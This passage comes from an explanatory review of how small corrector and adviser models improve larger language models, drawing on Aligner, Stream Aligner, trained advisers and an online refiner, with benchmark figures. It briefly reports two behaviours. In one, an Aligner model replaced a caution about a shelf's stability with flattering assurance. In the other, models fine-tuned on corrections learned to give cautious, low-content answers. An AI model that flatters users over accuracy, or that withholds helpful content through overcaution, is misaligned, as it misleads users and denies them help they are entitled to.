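Aligner barely improved GPT-4's scores on tests with definite answers. The two smaller correctors each raised them by about 0.1% on MATH and 0.7% on MMLU. The same two correctors raised Llama 2 7B's MATH scores by 9.6% and 12.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest that Aligner tends to copy the original answer when a question is unlike its training data. This would explain why it did not lower GPT-4's scores, as a weak model that rewrote answers freely probably would have.

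The large gains came on measures where tone and completeness matter. GPT-4 often refused a harmful request in a few words, and Aligner added an explanation of the risks. Such an explanation can make a refusal more useful, and a small model can learn to add one from examples.

Other changes are less clearly improvements. When a user said they had built a shelf from odd parts, Llama 2 70B congratulated them and offered to discuss the shelf's stability. The 13-billion-parameter Aligner removed the mention of stability, assured the user that the shelf would be sturdy, and added a long, rambling offer of encouragement. A judge looking for empathy might prefer Aligner's answer, but the original was more careful about the shelf's stability.

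Aligner's benefit also looks smaller beside another simple method, in which Llama 2 70B writes five answers and the system picks the best. On the two sets of harmful questions, Aligner's net win rates over the chosen answers were only 1.4% and 2.3% for helpfulness, and 3.6% and 4.0% for harmlessness. Its net win rate for empathy was still 81.3%.

On AlpacaEval, the 2-billion-parameter Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, above GPT-4o's 57.5%. Ji and colleagues label this a "community report". The win rate is adjusted for length, so wordiness is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but a judge's preference for a certain tone or layout still could. The result suggests that the corrected answers were modestly more appealing, but it doesn't show that they contained more knowledge.

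The small size of these correctors also understates what went into them. GPT-4 wrote many of the revisions in Aligner's training data, so when Aligner corrects GPT-4, it may partly be applying patterns learned from GPT-4.

### An 8-billion-parameter corrector against a 70-billion one

Stream Aligner offers better evidence on reasoning because it was tested on math problems, whose answers are right or wrong. Lou and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to correct a copy of itself. After 15 rounds, accuracy had risen by about 3.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the 8-billion-parameter corrector. After 20 rounds, the larger corrector's gain was 4.1 points.

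Lou and colleagues take the narrow gap as evidence that the method draws out knowledge the main model already has. But the gap could also be narrow because the large corrector, which started with the same knowledge as the main model, had little to add either.

The corrector's size mattered more when the main model was Llama 3 8B. A corrector with 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by 11.3 points, and one with 2 billion raised it by 6.1 points in nearly half the time. A corrector with half a billion parameters also helped. All these correctors were trained on revisions by GPT-4 and two other large models, so some of the gain may come from those models' knowledge.

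### Advice instead of corrections

An adviser model leaves the writing to the main model, which may ignore bad advice. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues trained small open models as advisers by reinforcement learning in *How to Train Your Advisor* (2026, first released in 2025). The adviser writes several pieces of advice for each task, the main model attempts the task with each one, and training makes the advice that led to good results more likely. For complicated tasks, the main model writes a draft, then revises it after reading the adviser's comments.

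The advisers trained with cheap main models, and the researchers then used them with newer, stronger ones:

| Task and measure | Main model in training | Alone | With adviser | Stronger main model | Alone | With adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating taxes, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translating Kalamang, a language with few speakers, text similarity | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
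| Fixing software, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

The tax result is the clearest example of a small model improving a much stronger one on questions with right or wrong answers, though the test had only 25 cases. Training was essential, since an untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 52.0%. On software problems, the adviser saved the stronger model steps without reducing the share of problems solved. The paper's abstract gives a 24.6% reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the reduction for Gemini 3 Pro was 17%.

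The adviser helped most when it had learned something that the main model lacked. GPT-5 already translated Kalamang nearly as well as a human expert, so the advice added little. An adviser also did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results on MATH-500. But advisers that had learned each user's preferred review length or reading level greatly improved GPT-5's results, because they supplied information that GPT-5 could not have had without them.

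The newest main models in these experiments are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, so none of the experiments tested a small corrector or adviser on a main model released in 2026. Models from 2026 make fewer errors than GPT-4 or Llama 2 on the same questions, so the break-even condition suggests that results from those older models are a poor guide to how a corrector would do with the newer ones.

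### Training the main model on the corrections

A developer with access to the main model's weights can use a corrector to help train the model before release, instead of running the corrector in every conversation. Ji and colleagues paired each original answer with Aligner's correction and trained the main model on these preference pairs. Over three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, safety improved and helpfulness rose each time. Ordinary repeated training on preferences raised helpfulness but left the answers unsafe.

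A second experiment had mixed results. The scores below are net win rates, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. Supervised fine-tuning used only the corrected answers, while RLHF and DPO used both answers in each pair.

| Main model | Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 14.0% | 63.7% |
| Alpaca 7B | RLHF | −38.9% | 62.6% |
| Alpaca 7B | DPO | −51.3% | 57.1% |
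| Alpaca2 13B | Supervised fine-tuning | 28.4% | 59.6% |
| Alpaca2 13B | RLHF | 21.6% | 43.9% |
| Alpaca2 13B | DPO | −9.6% | 68.4% |
| Alpaca2 70B | Supervised fine-tuning | 8.2% | 61.6% |

Every method made the answers much safer, but three of the seven runs made them less helpful. Ji and colleagues say the models had learned to give cautious answers with little content. The original answers all came from Alpaca 7B, so the two larger models learned from corrections of another model's mistakes.

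For Alpaca 7B, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner in ordinary use averaged 36.6% for helpfulness and 58.9% for harmlessness. By comparison, supervised fine-tuning on the corrections kept all of the safety gain but less than half of the helpfulness gain.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, generate corrections while the main model is learning:

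1. The main model answers a question and receives a reward.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the refiner, reads the question, the answer and, in the programming tests, the reward. Its prompt asks it to repeat a correct answer and make minimal changes to a faulty one.
3. If the refined answer earns a higher reward, training also makes the main model more likely to write that version. Otherwise the software discards it.

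The refiner works from a prompt and has no special training. On four programming tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.2% before training, 29.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 33.0% after training with the refiner. Using the refiner made training take 48% longer, but the finished model runs without it.

As the main model improved, the share of answers that the refiner made better fell below 10%, and more of its changes made answers worse. Part of the fall was inevitable because more answers were already right. The bad changes were kept out of the training because the software could run each program and compare rewards. A corrector in everyday use rarely has such a test.

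A separate model is least necessary when the developer can train the main model and measure success. Asawa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B as the main model on Kalamang, where it initially scored 31.2. A 3-billion-parameter adviser raised the score to 39.0, and training the main model directly raised it to 42.4. The adviser achieved about 70% of the improvement from direct training without changing the main model's weights, so the method would also work with a closed model.
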